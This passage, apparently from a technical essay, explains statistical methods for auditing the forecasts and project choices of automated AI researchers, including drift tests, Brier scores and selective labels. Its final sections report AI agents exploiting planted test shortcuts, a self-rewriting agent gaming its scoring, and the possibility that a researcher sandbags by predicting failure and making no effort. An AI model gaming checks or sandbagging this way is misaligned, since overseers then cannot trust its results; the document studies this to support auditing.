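The false-alarm rate over the whole future is at most the sum of the error rates of the two limits, for example 5 percent if each is 2.5 percent. The baseline comes from held-out data, so the test avoids the optimism that Giacomini and Rossi had to correct for. Because of the tolerance, the test ignores changes in the data that do little harm. In experiments with corrupted images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that moving the digit within the image reduced the model's accuracy the most, though it is arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye. With photographs in fog, only the thickest fog consistently set off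 the alarm.

A small baseline sample limits this test, as it does the breakdown test. With 1,000 held-out cases, the upper limit on the baseline error rate in the simulation was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With the 5-point tolerance added, the lower limit on the new error rate had to be more than about 7.5 points above the measured rate to set off the alarm. A model that became 6 points worse would usually not set it off, despite exceeding the tolerance.

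Averaging the loss since deployment also delays detection. If the expected loss rises by 0.10 after 500 steps and the tolerance is 0.05, the average increase doesn't exceed the tolerance until step 1,000, and evidence of a violation can only start to accumulate after that.

The gambler has a similar problem. If A and B are equally good for 100 months while the gambler keeps staking 40 percent, the starting dollar typically shrinks to about a sixtieth of a cent. If B then becomes better, reaching $20 takes about 142 months instead of 36. Cautious strategies bet little before a change, but they take time to raise the stake after it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that the median delay of one such method grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 unchanged observations. Related methods rank each new observation among all earlier ones, so post-change observations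 gradually make later ones look normal, much as a breakdown becomes harder to see once a rolling baseline includes it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that goes back to the statistician Gary Lorden. The analyst starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them rejects. Data from before the change cannot slow down the test that began when the change happened. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it only ensures an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, where δ is the error rate of each test. A δ of 5 percent guarantees an average of only 20 steps. Guaranteeing 1,000 steps requires a δ of 0.1 percent, so each gambler must reach $1,000. In the example, that takes about 84 months, whenever the change comes. For a related detector, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay depends inversely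 on how much the loss has risen.

These tests all require true outcomes, which may be expensive to label. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label most of the cases and a few true labels to correct it. Suppose the second model finds errors in 12 percent of 10,000 new answers. On 200 answers with true labels, it finds errors in 10 percent when the real figure is 14. Its figure is 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16 percent. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, though a bad one makes it noisier. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as before. In experiments on image classification, language models and telecommunications, Zhang, Cai and colleagues report more accurate and timely monitoring than with existing methods that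 use only true labels or none.

The labelling model can change too, for example when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a second betting test that monitors only the labelling model by having it repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled cases. If its scores move away from the human labels, the change is in the labelling model. In the same paper, an ordinary test run at a fixed level after every step raised a false alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

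Many companies monitor only a model's inputs, which requires no labels. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of such monitoring and found that one common measure, the population stability index, often raised false alarms when each batch had fewer than about 200 cases. The index compares the share of inputs in each of several ranges with the share in a reference sample, and in small batches these shares vary more by chance. Engineers who get too many alarms start to ignore them or turn them off. Inputs can also change without affecting the model's accuracy. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) therefore considers tests for harmful changes better suited to governance than tests for any change.

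Choosing a measure still means guessing what kind of change will occur. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that a monitor may have almost no power if the measure fixed at the start doesn't match the change that later occurs. It proposes adapting the measure during monitoring, which betting methods allow if each bet is fixed before the next outcome is seen.

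### Comparing the delays

The table uses the earlier example, in which B becomes better by 0.4 a month with noise of 0.7. For the first two methods, it gives the number of months after the change until the expected statistic crosses its threshold. For the chart, it gives the average delay. The confidence sequence is the simplest version in Choe and Ramdas's work, with its tuning constant set to 10 and the size of the noise known.

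| Method | Change after month 50 | After month 150 | After month 500 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacomini and Rossi's sequential test, T = 50 | 52 | 82 | 143 | 5% over the whole future |
| Confidence sequence | 55 | 83 | 143 | 5% over the whole future |
| Page's CUSUM chart, watching for B only | 25 | 25 | 25 | one per 1,000 months on average |

An analyst who knew the date of the change and ran one ordinary test 24 months later would detect it 80 percent of the time. The CUSUM chart comes close to that without using the date, but it also requires a guess at the size of the change. Its false-alarm rate holds only if the losses are independent or the analyst adjusts h for their correlation.

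The first two rows are nearly identical because the thresholds have almost the same form. Divided by √t, the limit for the confidence sequence is

√[(1 + ρ/t) × (5.99 + ln(1 + t/ρ))]

where ρ is the tuning constant, and the logarithm plays the same part as ln(t/T) in the sequential test. The assumptions differ more than the delays. The sequential test relies on a long historical record and an estimate of the long-run variance, and a wrong estimate of that variance was behind many of the false alarms and missed reversals in earlier sections. The confidence sequence is valid from the first forecast and needs no long-run variance. It estimates the average difference that one could have expected given everything known before each outcome, so any predictable run of good months counts as a real advantage for as long as it lasts.

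The method requires a known limit on the losses or on how widely they vary. Probability forecasts meet this requirement easily because their squared error lies between 0 and 1, but errors in inflation forecasts have no natural limit. For such cases, Choe and Ramdas offer a large-sample version without the exact guarantee.

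## Turning research judgement into forecasts that can be scored

All of these tests need a list of forecasts, each with an outcome and a loss. Researchers rarely keep one, and usually describe a project only afterwards, calling it promising, disappointing or a useful failure.

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses experiments and either runs them or passes them to another system. Its judgement can be scored if, before a project starts, it states the probability that the project will meet a specific criterion by a specific date. For example, it might give a 60 percent chance that, by 30 November, a new training method will lower a model's error rate on a named test by at least 2 percentage points, averaged over five runs. The outcome is scored as 1 if this happens by the deadline and 0 if it doesn't.

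### What to write down

Grantmakers were keeping logs like this before AI systems chose experiments. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes a form that staff at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, could fill in when recommending a grant. It has spaces for a confidence level, a prediction, a date and a later score of true, false or not assessed. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, built a database of 660 forecasts about its grants from 2021 to 2023, and 198 had results when it first analysed them.

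*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is the closest equivalent for AI systems. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team, for a total of 415 experiments. For each experiment, the agent registered one number that the experiment would produce and a threshold for it to pass. The agent committed to all five experiments before giving a probability for each and ranking them. A separate AI system then implemented the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones. To settle the outcomes, Kanke deleted that system's results and reran its code on a new machine. A limit on computing time served as the deadline.

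An audit that runs for months needs a fuller record.

| Entry | Example | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Eight candidate experiments, with a probability for each | Distinguishes a good choice from a good list |
| Probability | 60 percent | Gives the loss once the outcome is known |
| Criterion | Error rate at least 2 points lower, averaged over five runs | Prevents a later change in what counts as success |
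| Deadline | 30 November | Turns an unfinished project into a failure |
| Model version | Version number, settings, prompt and tools | Dates any change in the forecaster itself |

The log should record the settings because they can change unintentionally. In Kanke's study, one model's replies kept reaching the output limit, so the software repeated those requests at a lower reasoning effort. As a result, 30 of the 415 registrations were made at a different setting, and in an unlabelled log they would appear to come from the same forecaster.

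The auditor also has to confirm that each entry predates its result. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), a paper on how to spend an optimisation budget for language-model agents, records every prediction in a dated file version that precedes the version with the outcome. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a contest for AI forecasters, uses a stricter method. Each agent first publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its probabilities and a secret number. After the deadline, the agent reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the probabilities haven't changed. Competitors can't copy the probabilities before they are revealed.

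Writing predictions down may not make the researcher any better. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) required an AI agent to predict a score before each change to its code and then explain any difference from the result. These steps made the agent's reasoning look more coherent, but it scored worse than a much simpler loop. The log of predictions is therefore mainly useful to the auditor.

### Why the hit rate misleads

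The hit rate is the share of chosen projects that met their criterion. A researcher can raise it just by choosing safer projects. Suppose one researcher takes on 100 projects that each have a 90 percent chance of success, and another takes on 50 with a 60 percent chance and 50 with a 20 percent chance. Their expected hit rates are 90 and 40 percent. But if a safe success is worth 1 and an ambitious one is worth 5, the safe researcher's expected total is 90 and the ambitious researcher's is 200.

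The hit rate also depends on how strictly the researcher words the criterion. Some of the agents in Kanke's study required only that the measured number exceed the threshold, while others required a whole confidence interval to exceed it. Among the experiments that AI auditors considered sound, 96 of 213 met the looser criterion, compared with 28 of 125 for the stricter one. The two models that usually chose the stricter criterion also proposed less obvious experiments, so strictness may not explain the whole gap. But it clearly mattered in one case, where four sets of proposals tested the same question and all three AI reviewers read all four results as supporting the hypothesis. The three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of 8 points failed.

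A failed experiment can also be worth funding. Kanke's reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their criterion, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. A paper can also report a hit rate without claiming much for it. *Coverage, Not Credit* got 19 of 28 scored predictions right but describes the count as "bookkeeping, not a success rate" because some criteria were stricter than others.

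### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

If a project's true chance of success is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected squared error of a forecast is lowest only when the researcher states the true probability, so exaggeration increases it. For a project with a 60 percent chance of success, the expected error is 0.24 if the researcher says 60 percent, 0.28 if they say 80 percent and 0.40 if they say 100 percent. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

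The second term is the loss that no forecaster can avoid. It is 0.24 for a project with a 60 percent chance of success but 0.09 for one with a 90 percent chance, so choosing safe projects improves the Brier score as well as the hit rate. To remove this advantage, the auditor can score a benchmark forecaster on the same projects. If the benchmark's probability is b, its expected loss minus the researcher's is (b − q)² − (p − q)², because the unavoidable loss cancels.

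The table applies this to the two researchers above, assuming both always state the true probability. Each researcher's benchmark is a forecaster who always states that researcher's overall hit rate.

| | Safe researcher | Ambitious researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Benchmark's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Gain over the benchmark | 0 | 0.04 |

The safe researcher has a better hit rate and raw Brier score, but only the ambitious researcher's probabilities help a funder tell the projects apart.

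A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates this ability from calibration:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall success rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how far the frequencies at different stated probabilities differ from the overall rate. Open Philanthropy's log had 382 true predictions and 361 false ones, so its uncertainty was 0.25. Prieto gives a Brier score of 0.217 and a resolution of 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. The staff's probabilities were therefore mostly right on average but did little to separate the predictions that came true from those that didn't. Prieto reports a colleague's intuition that separating them takes research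 on each question, whereas staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto also warns that staff typically chose their own questions and scored their own answers, which could have made the results look better than they should. Kanke's rerun on a new machine removes the self-scoring.

### Choosing a benchmark

The simplest benchmark is a base rate, the share of similar projects that succeeded. For each paper, Kanke used the success rate of the experiments based on the other six papers, so that no paper's results affected its own benchmark. This benchmark had a Brier score of 0.240, compared with 0.192 for the agents.

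The choice of pool can make a base rate too easy to beat. Suppose 40 percent of the projects in a pool succeed, and the safe researcher picks only those with a 90 percent chance and forecasts 90 percent for each. The expected gain over the base rate is (0.4 − 0.9)², or 0.25 per project, even though the researcher has only identified the easy projects. Using a separate base rate for each level of difficulty removes most of that credit, if someone other than the researcher assigns the levels.

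Forecasts can also be compared with simple rules. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) studies AI researchers that design experiments for another AI system to run. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the earlier results of the same run. They compared the models with two rules, which predicted that the score would equal either the last score or the best so far. To make tasks comparable, they divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in that run. The average error was 0.608 for the last-score rule and 0.561 for the best-score rule. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that chance alone causes an error of at least 0.211, so no forecaster could improve on the better rule by more than about 0.35.

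Kanke's simple rule for choices, as opposed to predictions, was to take the experiment the agent wrote down first. This rule picked the auditors' favourite about as often as the agent's own ranking did, and both did much better than a random pick. An auditor who compared the agent only with random choice would have given its ranking too much credit.

Comparing a system's results with and without its judgement shows what the judgement contributes. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, treat research choice as predicting which candidate most deserves a share of a fixed budget. With these predictions, their agent took about 15 hours to reach a level that took it 24 hours without them. Smith compared ten versions of his agent with the best of repeated independent attempts by the same model, and seven versions failed to beat it.

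A benchmark can also be another forecaster who reads the same proposal. Kanke gave a fresh copy of each model only the paper and the registered experiments. This tests whether the agent learned anything from its own reading and searching that the registration doesn't already reveal. Kanke found no measurable advantage for the agent.

The mean of a panel's probabilities is harder to beat than its average member whenever the members disagree, even if none of them has special knowledge. For any one project, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean probability plus the variance of their probabilities. In Kanke's study, the six models acting as judges had an average Brier score of about 0.193, while the mean of their probabilities scored 0.179. The difference implies that a judge's probability was typically about 0.12 away from the panel's mean.

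In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked experienced researchers to score AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers reported strong confidence, and estimated that humans agreed on 77 percent of them. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work, reports 83 percent under a more usual measure, but that measure covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures are based on human preference, so a model would get credit for preferring a proposal that the panel liked even if the project later failed.

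Jaffe and Sherburn instead compare results. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each task as the benchmark. The best of several attempts is partly lucky (Hansen's selection effect), so a typical expert would be easier to beat. Other choices make a human benchmark too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses 129 moments at which a researcher took a detour, and another model judged with hindsight whether the AI or the human had suggested the better next step. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The moments were chosen for human mistakes, so beating the human half of the time wouldn't show that the AI's judgement is equal.

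### Applying the three tests

Kanke ran each combination of model, paper and set-up (alone or as a team) only once, and Prieto reported averages over a whole record, so neither tested for a change over time. Giacomini and Rossi designed their tests for economic forecasts, but the tests could also check for such a change in a research log. The rest of this section extends their tests, and Rossi and Sekhposyan's, to research logs.

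For the breakdown test, the baseline is the system's average loss on past judgements of the kind it learned from. For instance, Srujan Mule and colleagues trained models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on public leaderboards (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026). Wen and colleagues had earlier built a similar set of paired ideas from conference papers (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). The surprise loss is the Brier loss on a live project minus the baseline. The past judgements should come from a validation set that the system didn't train on, because a large model can fit its training examples almost perfectly.

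Live projects that are harder to predict can look like a breakdown. Suppose every validation project had a true chance of 90 or 10 percent, while every live project has a chance of 60 or 40 percent. A researcher who always states the right probability has an expected loss of 0.09 on the validation projects and 0.24 on the live ones. The surprise loss averages 0.15, and with enough projects the test will signal a breakdown.

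To find out whether the probabilities themselves have become worse, the auditor can subtract the loss that each probability implies, p(1 − p). Because x is either 0 or 1, the result simplifies to

(p − x)² − p(1 − p) = (x − p)(1 − 2p)

This has an average of zero for a calibrated researcher, however hard the projects are, and a positive average for an overconfident one. It is also zero whenever p is 50 percent, so a researcher who always says 50 percent will pass.

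The fluctuation test uses the benchmark's loss minus the researcher's on each project. The auditor should order the projects by forecast date, since that is when the researcher made the judgement, even if the results arrive in a different order. An auditor who only wants to know whether the researcher has fallen behind the benchmark can use a one-sided version, as *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) does for inflation forecasts.

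The loss differences are noisy, so the fluctuation test needs a long record. Suppose the benchmark gives every project a 50 percent chance, and the researcher correctly gives half of them 70 percent and the rest 30 percent. The expected gain per project is 0.2², or 0.04. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the variance of the gain is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², which gives a standard deviation of 0.18. With a window of 30 percent of the record, the expected path reaches the boundary of 3.012 only if the window contains about 190 projects, which requires a record of about 635. With about 130 projects, a single one-sided test of the average gain would detect the same advantage 80 percent of the time.

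Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that the forecaster and the benchmark typically differ by 0.15, and calculate that detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts and detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 56. The figure of 56 is too low for a forecaster who states the true probabilities, because a difference of 0.15 gives an expected gain of only 0.15², or 0.0225. A gain of 0.05 requires a typical difference of about 0.22, which also makes the gain noisier, and the same formula then gives about 124 forecasts.

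If the log includes the model version, the auditor already knows one plausible date for a change. They can compare the average gain before and after an update using an ordinary test with a threshold of 1.96, instead of searching over dates, which would require a higher threshold. The advantage may also depend on conditions. A researcher might judge routine improvements well but do badly just after a breakthrough changes the field. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) mentions a test for forecasters whose relative accuracy depends on a recurring state, such as a recession, which might suit this case.

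The rationality test regresses the forecast error, x − p, on the forecast, p, in moving windows. The intercept and slope should both be zero. Sometimes the bias is so large that no test is needed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted 77 percent success and achieved 22 percent. Very confident forecasts can also reveal a bias in a small sample. Open Philanthropy's log had only eight scored predictions above 90 percent, and slightly more than half came true. If each had a 95 percent chance of coming true, a result that bad would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The auditor can also add to the regression anything the researcher knew when making the forecast, such as the project's cost or whether it was an obvious follow-up to a published paper. If one of these predicts the errors, the researcher gave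 it too much or too little weight.

### A worked audit

Suppose an automated researcher gives each of 40 projects a 60 percent chance of success, and 18 succeed. If the 60 percent forecast were right and the projects were independent, the expected number of successes would be 24, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 3.10.

z = (18 − 24) / 3.10 = −1.94

The exact probability of 18 or fewer successes is about 0.04, so a one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the claim. With one more success, the probability would have been 0.07 and the test would not have rejected it. The researcher's Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. Because the researcher gave the same probability every time, the test checks only for bias.

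The evidence is weaker if 60 percent is the researcher's past success rate instead of a stated forecast. Suppose 24 of 40 earlier projects succeeded. That earlier rate is uncertain too, just as the in-sample loss is in the fixed-scheme breakdown test. The two records together have 42 successes in 80 projects, or 52.5 percent, so the standard error of the difference between the rates is √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2/40), or 0.112. The difference of −0.15 gives a z of −1.34 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. The same 18 successes are therefore evidence against a stated 60 percent but don't establish that the researcher has become worse.

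Three features of a real log would change the first result.

- **Varied probabilities.** If the researcher had said 80 percent for 20 projects and 40 percent for the other 20, the expected number of successes would still be 24. The standard deviation would fall to 2.83, because outcomes are less variable when the chances are further from 50 percent, and z would be −2.12.
- **Related projects.** Suppose the 40 projects came from eight research programmes of five projects each, and outcomes within a programme had a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the total would double, and z would be −1.37. Projects that depend on the same idea tend to fail together, so this correction may often be large.
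- **Repeated checks.** An auditor who looks at the log after every project needs a stricter threshold. Take the gambler from the previous section, now betting against the 60 percent claim at fair odds. Even with the best constant stake in hindsight, $1 would have become only about $6 after the 40 projects, well short of the $20 needed to reject.

The audit also had little chance of detecting a moderate decline. If the true success rate had fallen to 50 percent, 40 projects would have produced 18 or fewer successes only about 32 percent of the time. The table shows how many independent projects an auditor needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 percent with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

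| True success rate now | If 60% is a fixed claim | If 60% comes from an equally long earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 | 1,210 in each record |
| 50% | 150 | 305 in each record |
| 45% | 67 | 136 in each record |
| 40% | 37 | 76 in each record |

As in the breakdown test, a long live record can't make up for a short earlier one. If the 60 percent came from 40 earlier projects, the auditor would never have more than about a 35 percent chance of detecting a fall to 50 percent, however many new projects they scored.

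A human researcher who finishes three projects a year would need 50 years to finish 150. Small automated experiments are much quicker. In Kanke's study, a set of five cost about $15 on average for an agent working alone, including the agent's own work, and the median implementation took 12 minutes. At that price, 150 experiments would cost about $460.

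## Projects never tried, slow results and outcomes the researcher can influence

An inflation figure is published every month, whatever the economist predicted, but a research project has an outcome only if somebody runs it. An automated researcher often makes the forecast, decides whether to run the project and then does the work. The worked audit ignored this by treating 40 outcomes as a fair sample of one unchanging researcher's judgement, in a field that the researcher didn't affect.

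### Projects that never run

Suppose a researcher considers 200 candidate projects, gives 100 of them a 70 percent chance of success and the rest a 20 percent chance, and runs only the first 100. Seventy succeed, so the record shows perfect calibration. But if 50 of the rejected projects would also have succeeded, the researcher badly underrated the rejected half of its list, and the log does not show this.

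Projects never tried have no outcomes to check forecasts against, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), is bail. Only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return to court, so we can't tell from court records what the jailed defendants would have done. Research funders have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes a study of whether applications that divided reviewers later received more citations. The study covered only the 227 applications that were funded out of 2,063, and those with one enthusiast on a sceptical panel were the most likely to be left out.

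In the example, the results at 70 percent are still a fair test of the 70 percent forecasts, because the researcher chose projects by its stated probability alone. The record becomes misleading when somebody chooses projects using information that isn't in the log. Suppose the researcher gives each of 100 projects a 40 percent chance, and 40 would succeed. A human supervisor who knows the field runs the 50 she likes best, and 30 succeed. The logged success rate for 40 percent forecasts is 60 percent, so the researcher looks too pessimistic although its forecasts were right on average. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, an analyst can correct for the reasons behind a choice only after observing them.

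In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured how large the distortion can be at a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the loans the company accepted in the normal way, 39 percent defaulted, meaning the borrower missed at least three consecutive months of payments. The company also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66 percent of those defaulted. Since it had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, these rates imply that roughly 73 to 84 percent of the people it normally rejected would have defaulted. Most of its rejections were sound, but it needed the random loans to find that out. In a simulation, a check that used only accepted borrowers predicted that about 1 percent of the loans a model approved would default, when the true figure was 21 percent.

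Retraining on such a record can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. Ninety percent of applicants are of one type and 10 percent of another, and the lender's model can either treat the types alike or favour the rarer one. A lender who starts with a slight preference for the rarer type lends only to that type, and all of those loans are repaid. Retraining on them then pushes the preference as far as the model allows.

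### Paying for a few rejected projects

The most direct remedy is to run a random sample of the rejected projects. Suppose the researcher with 200 candidates can run 100 projects, and the auditor reserves 20 places for a random draw from the 100 the researcher rejected. If the forecast success rate of 20 percent is right, the chance that 8 or more of the 20 succeed is only about 3 percent. If the true rate is 50 percent, that chance is about 87 percent, so the audit will probably expose the error.

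The draw displaces better projects. If the forecasts are right, those 20 places produce 4 successes instead of 14, a loss of 10 of the 70 expected successes. If the drawn projects' true success rate is 50 percent, the loss is only 4.

Each rejected project had a one-in-five chance of running, so each result in the draw counts for five. If 10 of the 20 drawn projects succeed, the estimate is about 50 successes among all 100 rejected projects. Without a draw, the auditor knows only that the rejected projects would have produced between 0 and 100 successes, so the success rate for the whole list could be from 35 to 85 percent.

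Running some rejected projects at random also removes an incentive to dismiss difficult ones. If a researcher believes a project has a 50 percent chance of success, an honest forecast gets it run and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecast of 10 percent gets it rejected and incurs no loss. If rejected projects instead run one time in ten, and their losses are multiplied by ten, the dishonest forecast has an expected loss of 0.41. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a general theorem by Chen and co-authors from 2011, which shows that when forecasts determine a decision, a market for them guarantees honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding random choice by scoring forecasts of something observable for every option. In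 research, that could be the result of a small pilot of every candidate project, though the audit would then test forecasts of the pilots rather than of the full projects.

The loss from a random draw depends on how good the original ranking was. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17 percent and, in one scenario, a loss of half the amount due on a bad loan. On those terms, the company's random loans cost about $59 more each than its normal ones, or $117,000 in total. In *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), an algorithm that always picked the most promising applicants for interview had an estimated 32 percent of its picks hired. A version that favoured applicants it was uncertain about had 27 percent, still far above the 10 percent for human recruiters.

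Choosing projects at random may sacrifice little if the ranking contains little information. Wang describes 165 American heart and lung research grants that won funding below the usual cut-off when a stimulus law briefly relaxed it. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the line, though this doesn't establish that the two groups were equal. Rankings can still matter. Among 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, Wang found that those with the highest average review scores later earned more citations than a random draw would have, although he could verify later citations for only 69.8 percent of the papers, which creates a selection problem. This result suggests that a funder that only wants more good projects should move down its ranking, and use a random draw to find out whether the ranking works.

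Several research funders already run lotteries, but these can't be used to audit reviewers' judgments of the proposals they rated worst, because those proposals have no chance of being funded. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe two common designs. Some funders draw at random from every proposal above a quality threshold, while the Swiss National Science Foundation draws only among proposals too close to the funding line to separate. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder with a complete and correct probability model never needs a lottery to maximize its expected payoff, but their proof covers a single round of funding and leaves out the value of what the funder learns for later rounds.

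Differences between decision-makers can partly replace a random draw. Suppose proposals go at random to two managers, one of whom funds 80 percent and the other 40 percent. The auditor can take the generous manager's funded proposals, let the automated researcher discard half so that both groups make up 40 percent of proposals, and compare the success rate of the remainder with the strict manager's. The auditor knows every outcome in this comparison because all these proposals were funded. The contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this idea. It gives no information about the 20 percent that the generous manager refused.

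### Results that arrive late

Suppose a researcher starts 10 projects every month, each with a six-month deadline and a 60 percent chance of success. In each batch, one project succeeds in each of the six months, and the other four count as failures only at the deadline. An auditor looks at the last 12 batches, which are between 1 and 12 months old. The seven oldest are complete, with 42 successes in 70 projects. The five youngest have 15 successes and no failures so far. The hit rate among resolved projects is therefore 57 out of 85, or 67 percent, and it is 100 percent in the five youngest batches.

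The bias reverses if failures come early. If the four failures in each batch happen in the first month and the successes need all six months, the five youngest batches show 20 failures and no successes. The hit rate falls to 47 percent, and the researcher's performance seems to have collapsed recently. In both cases the true rate never changed, but a fluctuation test on the resolved projects could signal a reversal regardless of when the audit took place.

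*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in test sets for AI forecasters. A question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be settled early only if the answer is yes, so its presence in a set of resolved questions reveals the answer. At least 3.8 percent of one dataset and 10 percent of another had this flaw. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by now. For a research log, this means counting a project only after its deadline, even if it succeeded in the first week. The auditor in the example would then find 42 successes out of 70, the correct 60 percent, but would have to ignore the five youngest batches.

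An auditor can use those batches by treating their unresolved projects as censored. A censored outcome is one known only in part, here that the project hadn't succeeded by a certain age. The standard estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, works month by month. In their first month, 12 of the 120 projects succeeded, so 90 percent remained. Of the 99 that were still open and had reached a second month, 11 succeeded, so 8/9 remained. Continuing to month six gives

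0.9 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.40

so the estimated success rate is again 60 percent, this time using all 12 batches.

The researcher can also forecast when projects will succeed, for example a 10 percent chance of success within one month, 20 percent within two and so on up to 60 percent within six. The expected number of successes so far from the five youngest batches is then 15, with a standard deviation of 3.1 if the projects are independent. If only 8 have succeeded, z is −2.27, which is evidence of a problem before any of those 50 projects reaches its deadline.

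The method assumes that the reason a project is unresolved is unrelated to how it would have turned out. A project that started last month meets this condition, but one the researcher abandoned because it was going badly does not. If the log lists abandoned projects as unresolved, the estimated success rate will be too high. The log should therefore record them as failures at their original deadline, and nobody should be able to extend a deadline once work has started.

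### When the forecaster does the work

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts if the forecaster can't influence the project's chance of success. A researcher that carries out its own projects can get a perfect score by predicting certain failure and making no effort. Comparing its score with a benchmark's makes this worse, because the researcher would also gain 0.36 per project over a benchmark that always predicts a 60 percent chance of success. An auditor has to look at how much the projects achieved as well as how well the researcher predicted them.

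The opposite risk is that a project meets its criterion without being a real success. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raised the visible test score but didn't help on hidden data. AI judges decided that the agents had exploited the shortcut in 57 percent of runs, and the rate ranged from 21 to 76 percent across models. An explicit warning lowered the average by only about 6 percentage points. The researchers planted the shortcuts, so these rates don't show how often agents do this in ordinary research. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

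An audit would fail even if a researcher made only a moderate share of its failures look like successes. Suppose its true success rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, but it disguises half of its failures this way. The recorded rate is then 70 percent. A one-sided test would not detect the deterioration, and a test for bias might indicate that the researcher had become underconfident.

Fixing the criterion in advance stops the researcher from redefining success afterwards, but it doesn't close loopholes in the criterion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which agents exploited such loopholes, concludes that agents often satisfy an objective as written but not as intended, and that designers should distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. The auditor therefore also needs a measurement that the researcher never sees. In *BAITBENCH*, the median gap between visible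 and hidden accuracy was 25 percentage points in runs judged to be exploiting a shortcut and 0.5 points in the others. This difference is partly due to the judges having access to the hidden scores, but a 25-point gap is easy to check for.

Somebody other than the researcher should do the grading. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when a user mentioned investing in Anthropic than when the user mentioned OpenAI. A grader could similarly favour its own developer's systems. Prasad and colleagues checked how each judge treated agents from its own model family and found no significant favouritism. A second system can also run the experiments without knowing the forecasts, so the researcher can't influence how much effort goes into them. Kanke's study used a separate system for the implementation. When a separate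 system runs the experiments, the audit measures only the choice of projects, so it may misjudge a researcher whose strength is making difficult projects work.

### A new model every few months

An economist can build a record over decades, but a developer may replace the model behind an automated researcher several times a year, and the new version may differ in ways nobody intended. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent whose software was repeatedly rewritten, with rewrites kept or discarded according to a numeric grade. On a separate set of engineering tasks, the original agent gamed its scoring 55 percent of the time, and two later versions did so 39 and 32 percent of the time. The grade did not measure this behaviour. A recorded success from the first version is therefore weaker evidence than one from the last.

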